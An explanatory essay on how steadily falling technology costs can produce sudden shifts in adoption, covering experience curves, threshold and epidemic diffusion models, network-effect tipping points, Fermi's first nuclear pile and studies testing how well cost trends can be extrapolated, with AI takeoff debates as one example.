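# Anticipating Sudden Thresholds in Technologies Whose Costs Fall Smoothly

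## What is meant by a smooth trend and a sudden effect

The cost of many technologies, such as computer chips, solar panels and DNA sequencing, falls by a similar percentage each year, sometimes for decades. The effects on people and industries are often less steady. Little happens for a long while, and then a trade, a market or a medical routine changes within a few years. Forecasters would like to know how much warning the steady fall in cost gives of the sudden change, and why some changes come suddenly and others slowly.

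Andy Jones's *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025 that went online that December, gives three examples of smooth trends with sudden effects, including steam engines and computer chess. According to Jones, steam engines appeared in 1700 and improved by about 20% each decade for two centuries. For the first 120 years, horses "didn't notice at all". Between 1930 and 1950, the United States lost 90% of its horses. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year from 1985 on the Elo scale, a rating system used to predict how often one player will beat another. In 2000, a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer. Ten years later, the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

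The last example is Jones's own job at the AI company Anthropic. Worldwide spending on AI data centres had been doubling at a steady pace and had reached the equivalent of 2% of US GDP a year. In 2024 Jones and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 technical questions a month from new hires. That December Claude, Anthropic's language model, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later 80% of the questions had stopped reaching Jones, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at, by Jones's estimate, a thousandth of the cost. In each example, progress was steady but equivalence to the horse, the grandmaster or the employee came suddenly. The dates and rates are Jones's, and the full record on farm horses, chess ratings and office work is more complicated than Jones could cover in five minutes.

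### A constant percentage

A "steady" fall in price here means a fall by the same percentage each year, not by the same amount. A device that costs $1,000 and gets 20% cheaper every year costs $800 after one year, $640 after two, $512 after three and $107 after ten. The price after t years is P₀ × (1 − r)^t, where P₀ is the starting price and r is the yearly fall. This is exponential decline. Its pace can be given as a halving time, ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − r), which is 3.1 years for a yearly fall of 20%. The halving time doesn't depend on the starting price, so going from $1,000 to $500 takes as long as going from $10 to $5.

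On an ordinary chart, where each centimetre stands for the same number of dollars, these prices seem to fall steeply and then level off, because they drop by $200 in the first year and only $27 in the tenth. On a logarithmic chart, each centimetre stands for the same ratio, so the drop from $1,000 to $100 takes up as much height as the drop from $100 to $10, and the prices form a straight line. The number of devices that $1,000 will buy rises by 0.25 in the first year and by almost 1.9 in the tenth, so on an ordinary chart it seems to take off late. The steep early fall and the late take-off both come from the choice of chart, since the price fell by 20% every year. A break in trend, by contrast, is a lasting change in the yearly rate itself, such as from 20% to 40%, and it appears on the logarithmic chart as a bend.

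Most discussion of such straight lines relies on two regularities. The first, Moore's law, is named after Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the interval to two years. If the cost of making a chip stays about the same, the cost per component then halves every two years, a fall of 29% a year. Forecasters now use the name loosely for any technology whose cost falls at a constant rate over time.

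Under the experience curve, or Wright's law, cost depends on output instead of time, falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the count of all units ever made) doubles. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, described it for aeroplane manufacture in 1936. Cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, so each doubling reduces cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−w). A 20% reduction per doubling corresponds to a w of about 0.32. If cumulative production doubles every year, this rule gives exactly the price series in the example above, and nobody could tell from the prices alone which law was at work.

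Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the pace of production changes. Under Moore's law, a buyer who waits gets a cheaper device however many others buy one. Under Wright's law, somebody has to buy the expensive ones first, and a rush of orders lowers the price sooner, which can lead to more orders. Both laws summarise past data, and either can fail for a given technology.

### Cost, capability, adoption and consequence

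When people call a technology's progress smooth or sudden, they may have in mind any of four curves: its cost, its capability (what it can do), its adoption (how much people use it) or its consequences (what its use does to people and institutions). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, attribute much confusion to mixing these up. They study artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour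 until 2045 may both be right.

The gaps between the curves vary widely. Productivity gains across American manufacturing followed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, as Sarma and colleagues recount, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. User counts measure adoption, though, not how much the users benefited. Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, divides the sequence more finely, into four stages. A language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product that someone has to build on it. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. People and organisations adapt their habits to what the product allows only after that. Narayanan sees a big gap already between the model and the product, so testing the model does not show whether the product is useful.

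Jones's examples each compare a steady quantity with a sudden one, but the kinds of quantity differ. With horses, the steady quantity is the capability of engines, and the sudden one is a consequence of it, the collapse of the horse population. In chess, both quantities measure a program's capability. The steady one is its rating, and the sudden one is the share of games it wins against one particular kind of opponent. In the Anthropic example, the steady quantity is investment, and the sudden one is adoption within a single firm. "Steady progress, sudden equivalence" is therefore at least three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

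### A technology's share and the service it delivers

Adoption needs a further distinction, which came up in a 2021 *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* among Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Rob Bensinger and others who work on the risks of advanced AI. One reader responded by listing 50 technologies and marking 12 as plausibly having gone through a big discontinuity. One of the 12 was petroleum, which people had used since ancient times, though the industry took off only from about 1850.

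Shah answered that the quantity of petroleum in use is the wrong thing to look at, because use of a technology will shoot up whenever it replaces a worse one. Shah wanted to know whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances had jumped as well. There is reason to expect it had not, since many people had long been trying to improve both and had already found the easy improvements, so the next one was likely to be modest. By contrast, hardly anyone had been trying to maximise the use of petroleum for its own sake.

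Suppose the $1,000 device competes with an older product that does the same job for a constant $300, and every buyer chooses the cheaper of the two. The new device costs $328 in year five, so nobody buys it, but $262 in year six, so everybody does. Its market share rises from zero to 100% in a year, while the price of getting the job done falls by 13%. That price was constant before the switch and falls by 20% a year afterward, so its rate of change shifts suddenly, but the price itself does not jump.

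Which of the two matters depends on who is affected. Customers care about the service, which improves little in the year of the switch. The makers of the old product depend on its share, and they lose all of it that year. Jones spoke from the makers' side. The new hires at Anthropic could ask someone questions both before and after the switch, but their service also grew quickly, with Claude soon answering more than seven times as many questions as experienced colleagues ever had.

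### Two meanings of "abrupt"

People call a change abrupt when it is fast compared with either the past trend or the time they need to respond. A change often meets only one of these standards.

Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, measures sudden changes against the past trend. Her team looked for jumps in 37 technological trends and measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. By that measure, an overnight fall in the device's price from $1,000 to $107 would be a jump of ten years. Ten events were clearly jumps of more than a century each. The starkest was the atomic bomb. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength, and in 1945 the atomic bomb raised that to 4,500 times.

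The measure depends on which earlier trend one assumes. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. Grace found that an accelerating curve fitted warship sizes better, which reduces the jump to between 11 and 13 years. The jump also had little effect on the world at the time. The ship apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it.

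A change can also be sudden compared with the time people need to respond to it. Christiano has defined a "slow takeoff" of AI as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That path has no jump, but it includes four years of growth at 19% a year, which Sarma and colleagues call extremely rapid by historical standards. Jones's examples also look different by this measure, since the horses' decline took two decades, the grandmasters' one decade and Jones's own six months. Whether a change is sudden in this sense depends largely on who has to respond. A shopper can change brands in an afternoon, but a power grid or a school curriculum takes years to alter, so the same transition can be gradual for the shopper and abrupt for the school.

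### Why AI forecasters argue over this

In AI, inputs follow the smoothest curves. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to figures collected by Sarma and colleagues, and a model's prediction error falls by a predictable fraction with each doubling of computing power or data. These "scaling laws" have the same mathematical form as the experience curve.

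Some writers infer from smooth trends that change will be gradual. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites smooth relationships between computing power, data and performance across more than six orders of magnitude as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would redesign themselves faster and faster. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records the usual next step, which is that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond. This argument goes well beyond a scaling law, because it moves from inputs to capability to consequences and replaces "no faster than the past trend" with "slow enough to respond to".

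*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines the link between a model's general improvement and the jobs it can do. If a model's success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer, a small improvement moves a whole band of tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success, which catches the workers who do those tasks off guard. This is a crashing wave. If the success rate declines only gently with length, the same improvement raises it by a few percentage points on short and long tasks alike, which is a rising tide. The researchers tested more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work and found mostly rising tides. They conclude that governments still have time to prepare, but that a tide can rise quickly enough to disrupt labour markets.

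The participants in the 2021 conversation disagreed about how much weight to give history. Christiano argued that technologies in general, and machine learning in particular, improve quite gradually on the measures people care about, and that anyone who expects jumps ought to be surprised by every year without one in batteries or solar panels. Yudkowsky thought the arguments for gradualism sound plausible but fail in real life. Bensinger objected that physics doesn't depend on what humans find impressive, so the impact of the first system to reason like a scientist depends on how such reasoning works. He thought a long list of unimpressive first steam engines and telescopes had little bearing on that impact. Shah accepted that about a quarter of technologies might have a big discontinuity somewhere in their history, but put the chance of one occurring just as AI reaches human level at 5%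 or less.

Aeroplanes offer some support to both camps. The Wright brothers' first machine of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes then gained speed and range gradually, which did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so. By then the aeroplane that made the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record jumped. In 1957 long-range missiles likewise cut the time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. Grace thinks an observer could plausibly have predicted the missile jump, because an unpowered projectile has to leave at very high speed to travel so far, and rocket speeds were visibly climbing towards the required figure. However,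 the observer would have had to be watching rockets, because the record for Atlantic crossings gave no hint of the jump.

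## How a steady fall in cost can produce a sudden change

The $1,000 device went from no buyers to every buyer within a year because none of them would pay more than $300, the price of the older product. Real buyers have different limits. A hospital that runs a machine all day will pay more for it than a clinic that needs it once a week, so the hospital buys first as the price falls. How quickly a market switches to a new product depends on how much buyers' limits differ and how fast the price falls.

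### Two explanations of the S-curve

The share of people using a new technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Electric motors supplied about 4% of the power in American factories in 1898 and around 90% four decades later. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* surveys economists' explanations for this shape, two of which dominate.

In the threshold model, which economists also call the probit model, each user has a threshold price and adopts the technology once its cost falls to that price. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, lists the model's assumptions: users expect different benefits, most expect benefits near the middle of the range, and the cost stays constant or falls. Few users have very high thresholds, so adoption starts slowly. It speeds up as the cost falls through the range where most thresholds lie, then slows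 again when only users with low thresholds remain.

In the epidemic model, people lack information about a technology until they get it from someone who already uses it, so adoption can spread even if all users are alike and the price never falls. Karshenas and Stoneman's *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects* gives the number of new adopters per year as θ × (S/N) × (N − S), where S of N people have already adopted and θ measures how readily the information spreads. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slows again at the end because few people are left to adopt. Going from 10% to 90% adoption takes 4.39/θ years. This time doesn't depend on price, so in a pure epidemic, knowing every future price would not help a forecaster predict when people would adopt.

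Both models produce nearly the same S-shaped curve, so the curve alone doesn't show which one applies. In *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, Cabral proposes looking at how much each adopter uses the technology. In the threshold model, the heaviest users adopt first, so average use falls as lighter users join. In the epidemic model, adopters are a random sample of the population, so average use stays level.

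Researchers who have tested for both effects have tended to find them. Karshenas and Stoneman studied the spread of computer-controlled machine tools through British engineering firms and found strong evidence that differences between firms mattered and that firms learned from earlier adopters. Heiman, McWilliams and Zilberman (2022), in *Adoption of Innovations*, conclude that the models complement each other, though they also cite research in which word of mouth mattered much less once the researchers accounted for marketing spending.

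### The arithmetic of crossing a threshold

This section uses the threshold model because it links adoption to cost. Suppose the cost after t years is C(t) = C₀e^(−kt), where k is the yearly fall in its natural logarithm. A cost that halves every two years has k = ln 2 ÷ 2 = 0.347. Suppose also that the logarithms of users' threshold prices follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on ln M, where M is the median threshold, with a standard deviation s that measures the spread of thresholds. The model uses logarithms because users tend to differ by ratios, with one willing to pay twice or ten times as much as another.

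The users who have adopted by time t are those whose threshold is at or above C(t). Their share is

share(t) = Φ((ln M − ln C(t)) ÷ s),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve lying less than z standard deviations above its mean. Φ reaches 10% at z = −1.28 and 90% at z = +1.28. Between those two points the logarithm of the cost has to fall by 2.56 s, and it falls by k each year. Therefore

transition time = 2.56 s ÷ k.

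The table shows this for a cost that halves every two years. The second column expresses s in prices by comparing the most that two users would pay, one whom only 10% of others would outbid and one whom 90% would outbid.

| Spread of thresholds, s | Ratio of high to low threshold price | Transition time | Share adopted two years before the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 years | 0.03% |
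| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 years | 8% |
| 1.0 | 13 | 7.4 years | 24% |
| 1.5 | 47 | 11 years | 32% |

The cost falls along the same straight line in every row, so whether its effect takes eighteen months or eleven years depends only on how much the users differ.

The date of the change depends instead on the median threshold, M. Half the users have adopted when C(t) = M, so a forecaster who overestimates M by a factor of two will predict the change two years too early, whatever the spread. That error is tolerable if the transition takes 11 years, but if it takes 1.5 years, the forecaster will expect it to be over before it has properly begun. Early sales are little help in the faster case, because two years before the midpoint only about one user in 4,000 has bought the technology. The narrower the spread, the more a forecast depends on knowing M and k in advance, and past prices give only an estimate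 of k.

Threshold prices may also not follow a single bell curve. If half the users are firms and half are households, and the firms will pay eight times as much, then with s = 0.2 in each group, adoption rises to 50% in a year and a half, stalls, and resumes about six years after the first wave. An observer could easily mistake the plateau for a full market. The calculation also works for things nobody buys if the difficulty of a task replaces the threshold price, although a task with many steps that must all succeed can produce a steep rise in another way.

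Buyers who expect the price to keep falling have a reason to wait. In Karshenas and Stoneman's model, if other firms' purchases have no effect, a firm buys when a year's benefit covers the interest on the price plus the saving from buying a year later. If a machine never wears out and brings in $100 a year, and interest is 10%, a firm that ignores the trend will buy at $1,000. A firm that knows the price halves every two years will wait until it reaches $100 ÷ (0.10 + 0.347), or $224, which takes about four more years. If all firms wait in this way, every firm's price threshold falls by the same ratio, so the transition happens later but takes just as long.

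Greater profitability should work similarly, since doubling everyone's benefit doubles every threshold and only brings the date forward. The evidence doesn't fit this simplest version well. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) recounts Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. The time for half the larger firms to adopt ranged from 0.9 to 15 years, and the more profitable innovations spread faster once they had started. Zvi Griliches had found the same for hybrid corn in 1957. Perhaps news of a large profit spreads faster, as an epidemic model could allow. Griliches also found that the date by which farmers had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrid seed ranged from 1935 in parts of Iowa to 1949 in parts of Alabama, largely because breeders had to develop seed for each region, and a falling cost could not lead farmers to adopt hybrids before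 suitable seed existed.

### A moving rival

A threshold price usually depends on the price of some alternative, which may also change. Suppose each user adopts the new technology when it costs less than some personal multiple of the alternative's price, and the alternative's price rises at rate g. The logarithm of the ratio between the two prices then falls by k + g a year, and the transition time becomes 2.56 s ÷ (k + g).

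With s = 1.5 and k = 0.347, a rival whose price rises by 5% a year shortens the transition from 11 years to just under 10. If the rival's price instead falls by 18% a year (g = −0.2), the transition takes 26 years and starts later. A technology that costs eight times the median threshold reaches the midpoint in six years if the rival's price is constant, but in 14 years if it falls at that rate. If the rival's price falls as fast as the technology's own, the technology never gets closer to the midpoint.

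Old technologies sometimes improve under pressure from new ones. Hall cites Nathan Rosenberg's work on this "last gasp". The usual example is the sailing ship, whose productivity rose rapidly during the nineteenth century. An old technology can also become more expensive, which matters most when the new one improves slowly. At the pace Jones gives for steam engines, 20% a decade, k is only 0.018, so if the old technology's cost rises by 2% a year, the change happens more than twice as fast. Stokey describes something like this with American tractors. Their price fell most steeply before 1920, when few were sold, and rising farm wages later made the horse and its driver expensive. A forecaster watching only the tractor's price would have expected the change too early, so the old technology needs its own forecast.

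### A part that does not get cheaper

Users often pay for more than the device. According to Hall, Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that the full cost of adopting networked personal computers was about ten times the cost of the hardware, because firms also had to train staff and reorganise work. If those other costs stay the same, halving the hardware price lowers the total by 5%, and giving the hardware away lowers it by 10%.

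Let F be this fixed part, the bottleneck. The total cost is F + C(t), and its logarithm falls at the rate

k × C(t) ÷ (F + C(t)).

While C is much larger than F, the total falls almost as fast as the device's price in percentage terms. When the two are equal, the total falls half as fast, and it then slows further until it hardly moves. The device's price continues down its straight line on the logarithmic chart, which doesn't show that further declines now have little effect on the total.

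Suppose the median threshold is $500 and s is 0.5. With no fixed cost, adoption takes 3.7 years to rise from 10% to 90% of potential users. A fixed cost of $200 lengthens this to 7.1 years. With a fixed cost of $300, adoption never reaches 90%, because about 15% of users have thresholds below $300 and would refuse the device even if it were free.

A bottleneck can also delay a change and then make it sudden. If a device has become very cheap but regulation or the need for training keeps users away, removing that obstacle lets them benefit from the whole fall in cost at once. Factories, for example, had to redesign their layout to make good use of electric motors, so many switched only when they built a new plant. To predict when such a change will happen, a forecaster has to list every cost of using the device and estimate when the most persistent one will fall, which can't be worked out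 from the trend in the device's price.

### Adoption that makes further adoption attractive

So far each user has looked only at costs, but the number of other users often matters too. A fax machine, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, add that repairs and accessories are easier to find for popular products, and that buyers treat popularity as a sign of quality.

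Let n be the share of users who have adopted, and let full adoption lower the logarithm of the effective cost by b. If b = 0.69, universal use makes the device as attractive as halving its price would. Partial adoption has a partial effect, bn. Writing x for ln M − ln C(t), which rises by k each year, the share of adopters must satisfy

n = Φ((x + bn) ÷ s).

Now n is on both sides of the equation, because how many people want the device depends on how many have it. On a graph with the share who have the device on the horizontal axis and the share who would want it in that case on the vertical axis, the right-hand side of the equation is an S-shaped curve. The market can be in equilibrium only where this curve crosses the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. As the cost falls, the curve shifts to the left.

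If the curve is everywhere less steep than the diagonal, the two cross once, and the crossing rises smoothly as the cost falls. If the middle of the curve is steeper than the diagonal, they can cross three times. The middle crossing is unstable, since a few extra users there attract still more. As the cost falls, the low and middle crossings move together until they meet and disappear. The market then has to jump to the high crossing, the only one left.

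For the exact condition, solve the equation for x:

x = s Φ⁻¹(n) − bn.

The slope of x with respect to n is s ÷ φ − b, where φ is the height of the bell curve at the user who is just deciding whether to adopt. The curve is highest in the middle, at 1 ÷ √(2π), or 0.399, so the slope is never less than 2.51 s − b. If b is below 2.51 s, the slope is always positive and every further adopter requires a further fall in cost. If b is above 2.51 s, there is a range of n where the market can't settle as cost falls, so adoption jumps across it. In *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007) prove the general rule that, for single-peaked distributions, the critical ratio of social influence to spread is one divided by the distribution's peak height. For the logistic distribution, whose peak is slightly higher, the critical ratio is 2.21. Their model uses prices where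 this one uses logarithms, but the algebra is the same.

With b = 0.69 and s = 0.2, the condition holds easily. Adoption rises slowly to 21% and then jumps to 96% while the device still costs 36% more than the median threshold. The first 1% of users bought it only about six months earlier. If the price later rose, adoption would collapse only once the price was about 8% above the level that set off the jump. Granovetter and Soong point out that a seller could therefore cut the price briefly and then restore it without losing the new customers.

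A true jump in adoption requires strong feedback unless users are very similar. The cut in effective cost that full adoption must bring about to cause a jump rises from about 40% at s = 0.2 to 98% at s = 1.5. Weaker feedback still shortens the transition, to (2.56 s − 0.8 b) ÷ k. At s = 0.5 and b = 0.69, the transition takes 2.1 years, compared with 3.7 without feedback, and adoption never jumps.

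Small differences between populations can also have large effects, as *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) notes of an earlier model by Mark Granovetter, in which each person's threshold is a number of other adopters. If the device's price is held at 40% above the median threshold, with b = 0.69, adoption settles at 8% when s is 0.20 but at 83% when s is 0.25. A market survey could hardly detect this difference in spread, but the wider spread adds a few more people willing to buy at that price before others do, and they are just enough to draw in most of the rest.

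The jump does not appear as a vertical line in real sales figures, because users respond to the number of adopters they saw some time ago. Cabral shows that even a short delay turns the jump into an S-curve. American fax machines may be an example. Their number surged around 1987, and the pages sent per machine first rose and then fell, as Cabral's model predicts when users differ and network effects are strong. But fewer people seem to have shared each office machine as prices dropped. If that caused the fall in pages per machine, the figures fit an epidemic model with network effects just as well.

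The experience curve is another source of feedback. In *FTT:Power*, a model of the world's electricity supply, Mercure (2012) describes an "avalanche effect" of rising sales and falling costs once a new technology becomes competitive. The working life of existing power stations still limits the speed of change, unless owners scrap them early. A cost trend fitted to past prices already includes the learning from past sales, so a forecaster who adds this feedback to the trend would count it twice.

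Feedback can also turn negative. *Beyond Leaders and Laggards* (2025) cites research finding that policy changes and public arguments over cost slowed the adoption of solar power in Britain and Germany after it had taken off. Makers of the old product risk forecasting a gentle decline when their sales could fall suddenly. Dattée (2017), in *Convex drops in technological substitutions*, describes many such sudden falls and reproduces the pattern in simulations that combine prices, performance, information and differences between users.

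### The first nuclear pile

Near a jump, adoption behaves like a chain reaction. One new user makes the device more attractive and brings in m others, where m = bφ ÷ s. They bring in m² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + m + m² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − m). The total, including the first user, is two at m = 0.5, ten at m = 0.9 and a hundred at m = 0.99. When m reaches one, the total has no limit. The condition b > 2.51 s determines whether m passes one at some point during adoption.

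Enrico Fermi's group crossed the same kind of threshold with neutrons in Chicago on 2 December 1942. They had stacked layers of graphite and uranium into a pile on a squash court. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases more neutrons, but in a small pile too many of these escape or are absorbed by other atoms, and each chain dies out. As the pile grows, a smaller fraction escapes. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation.

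*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports measurements taken as the pile was built. Each night the group left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and each morning they measured the radioactivity it had picked up. The foil gave 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 221 at layer 29, 1,360 at layer 45 and 12,400 at layer 54. The counts rose ever more steeply, but the group could not tell from them where they would become infinite. The group therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count, which gave 390, 229, 70 and 9.5 at the same layers. This quantity was falling steadily towards zero at about layer 56, where the pile became self-sustaining.

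Theory alone had given less accurate predictions. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for. The group corrected the error with nightly measurements and used strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium to control the reaction during construction.

Once the pile crossed the threshold, the reaction grew slowly rather than exploding. With all the strips out, each neutron produced about 1.0006 successors, and the intensity doubled only about once a minute because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after a delay. With a strip one centimetre beyond the critical position, doubling took about four hours. The threshold was sharp, but the growth rate depended on how far past it the pile was and on the delay between generations.

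A seller could try Fermi's method by recording how many new users each 1% price cut brings in. If the response keeps growing, its reciprocal falls, perhaps towards zero. But the reciprocal also falls in markets that never jump. At s = 0.5 and b = 0.69, for example, m peaks at 0.55 and then declines. Fermi's group knew that each added layer would raise their number, but while m is still rising, the seller doesn't know whether it will reach one.

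### Thresholds that move

All these results assume that a user's threshold is fixed, but it often isn't. Four neighbours who would each pay $250 for a machine can buy one together when it costs $1,000. If the price halves every two years, sharing lets them start using it four years earlier. Sellers also lower the barrier with free training and introductory discounts.

Renting changes the model more deeply, because farm size no longer matters if farmers can hire a machine by the hour. Suppose farms differ greatly in how many hours they would use the machine (a spread of 1.5) but only slightly in what an hour of its work is worth to them (a spread of 0.2). If each farm has to buy its own, the spreads combine to about 1.51 and the transition takes 11 years. If farmers can rent, it takes 1.5 years. A forecaster who measured farm sizes perfectly but assumed that farms had to buy would badly overestimate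 the length of the transition, and ownership figures would leave out most of the change. Paul David's account of the mechanical reaper, in which a farm had to reach a certain size before the machine paid, depends on the assumption that each farm had to buy its own.

The formula still works if every threshold rises by the same percentage each year, because that percentage adds to k, as a rival's rising price does. But if people with low thresholds find ways to share while those with high thresholds don't, s shrinks during the transition and 2.56 s ÷ k no longer applies. The forecaster then has to follow the whole distribution from year to year.

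The objection also makes a good fit weaker evidence for the threshold model. An analyst who can choose the spread afterwards can fit the model to almost any S-curve, and David argued as early as 1969 that a serious test needs direct evidence about the distribution. A forecaster has to get that evidence before the change, from records of how much people use the existing alternative, what they pay for it and whether they could share or hire its replacement.

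## How well cost trends can be extrapolated

Predicting when a technology will cross a threshold means assuming that its cost will keep falling at its past rate, and many costs don't. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no lasting trend. Nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive since the first commercial plants. The price of solar modules, by contrast, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Several groups have tested how well a forecaster could have predicted such patterns from past figures alone.

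### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected every record they could find that gave the cost and production of a technology for at least ten consecutive years. They ended up with 62, the longest covering 39 years. Many were for chemicals, and others were for products such as transistors and beer.

They then used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data up to some past year, predicting the cost in a later year, and comparing the prediction with the actual cost. Repeating this for every possible pair of years produced 37,745 prediction errors.

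Nagy and colleagues compared six laws for predicting cost. Moore's law uses the date, and Wright's law uses cumulative production. A variant of Wright's law adds a one-year delay. Goddard's law uses only the current year's production, on the theory that costs fall because factories get bigger. The other two laws combine cumulative production with either annual production or the date. An extra parameter mostly fits noise in records this short, so the law that included the date fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

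Wright's law forecast costs slightly better than Moore's, mainly at long horizons. For all the remaining laws, if error is measured in powers of ten, its square root started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

### Shocks that last

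A forecaster who fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost treats an expensive year as a temporary departure from the line. This is a drawback when costs have recently risen. Nagy and colleagues' forecast for solar electricity, for example, began just after costs had been rising, so it opened with a sharp drop back to the long-run line.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest price instead. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. This is a random walk with drift. If k is the average yearly fall, as in the last section, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, then the forecast error after h years has variance

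σ² × (h + h²/p),

where p is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate k. The h term comes from new shocks piling up. The h²/p term comes from having misjudged k, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. The estimate of k depends only on the first and last prices in the record, so extra data help by making the record longer, not by filling it in.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, forecasting up to 20 years ahead from six years of data. Across 6,391 forecasts, the average squared error grew with the horizon much as predicted but was about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks in consecutive years tend to be similar. Once the model allowed for this correlation, it matched both the size and the spread of the errors. However, the correlation needed for the match (0.63 on the model's scale) was much higher than the average they measured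 in the individual records (0.25), so it may be compensating for something else the model omits.

Farmer and Lafond's model has no term for breaks in trend, so it counts any break in the data as noise. DNA sequencing, whose cost began falling much faster in 2008, has the largest yearly noise of all the technologies, at 0.83. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks happen but are too small and rare to make forecasting useless. In their data, forecasts also improved with longer records, which suggests that old prices usually remain relevant.

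The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, gas turbines and nuclear power. They could do this because they had the complete records. A forecaster halfway through one of those 13 records might have seen costs falling and expected the fall to continue. On the other hand, some of the noise comes from poor measurement, so better data would probably give better forecasts. For example, a television set from 1970 is a different product from one made in 1950.

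### Why production figures add so little

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) extended the random-walk method to Wright's law, tested it on 51 technologies and again found only a slight advantage over Moore's law. The advantage should be much larger, because the researchers in these tests base the Wright's law forecasts on actual later production, which no real forecaster would know.

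They explain that this is because the two laws agree when production grows at a constant rate, which it tends to do. Adding up production over the years also smooths out most of its fluctuations. If production grows by about 10% a year with yearly noise of 10%, the noise in the growth of cumulative production is only about 2%. For solar modules, the two laws predicted yearly falls in log cost of 0.1209 and 0.1213.

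A government that plans to double its orders needs to know whether extra production lowers the cost or a lower cost raises sales. It can't tell from data in which both change steadily, and Nagy and colleagues' data contain too few technologies with irregular growth to separate the two laws.

Costs are even harder to extrapolate for new technologies, because they have short records and their parts may get cheaper for different reasons. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, warns against treating total deployment as a stand-in for every cause of falling costs. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies of trend extrapolation and notes that no method is generally accepted as the best.

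### Experts and recent prices

Expert judgement is an alternative to extrapolation, but its record on energy is poor. Forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond. By contrast, pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describes a review of 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios, which found that projected costs for solar power, wind power and batteries had been too high.

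Even a reliable downward trend in costs can include years when costs rise. In 2025, the cost of electricity from new solar and wind projects rose worldwide, which BloombergNEF (2026), an energy research company, attributes to supply-chain constraints, less sunny and windy sites, and market reforms in China. PV Tech reports that the cost of battery storage fell by 27% that year to $78 per megawatt-hour, when BloombergNEF had expected $93. This short-range forecast missed by 16%, about the size of one ordinary yearly shock in the record for solar modules.

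The simultaneous rise in solar and wind costs matters for forecasts of when one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond calculated the odds that solar modules would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival that costs a third as much and whose price has no trend. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. Swings in the rival's price don't change that date, but they widen the range around it. The calculation assumes that the two prices vary independently. If the same shortage raises both, their ratio changes less than either price does, and the date when solar becomes cheaper is less uncertain than in the calculation.

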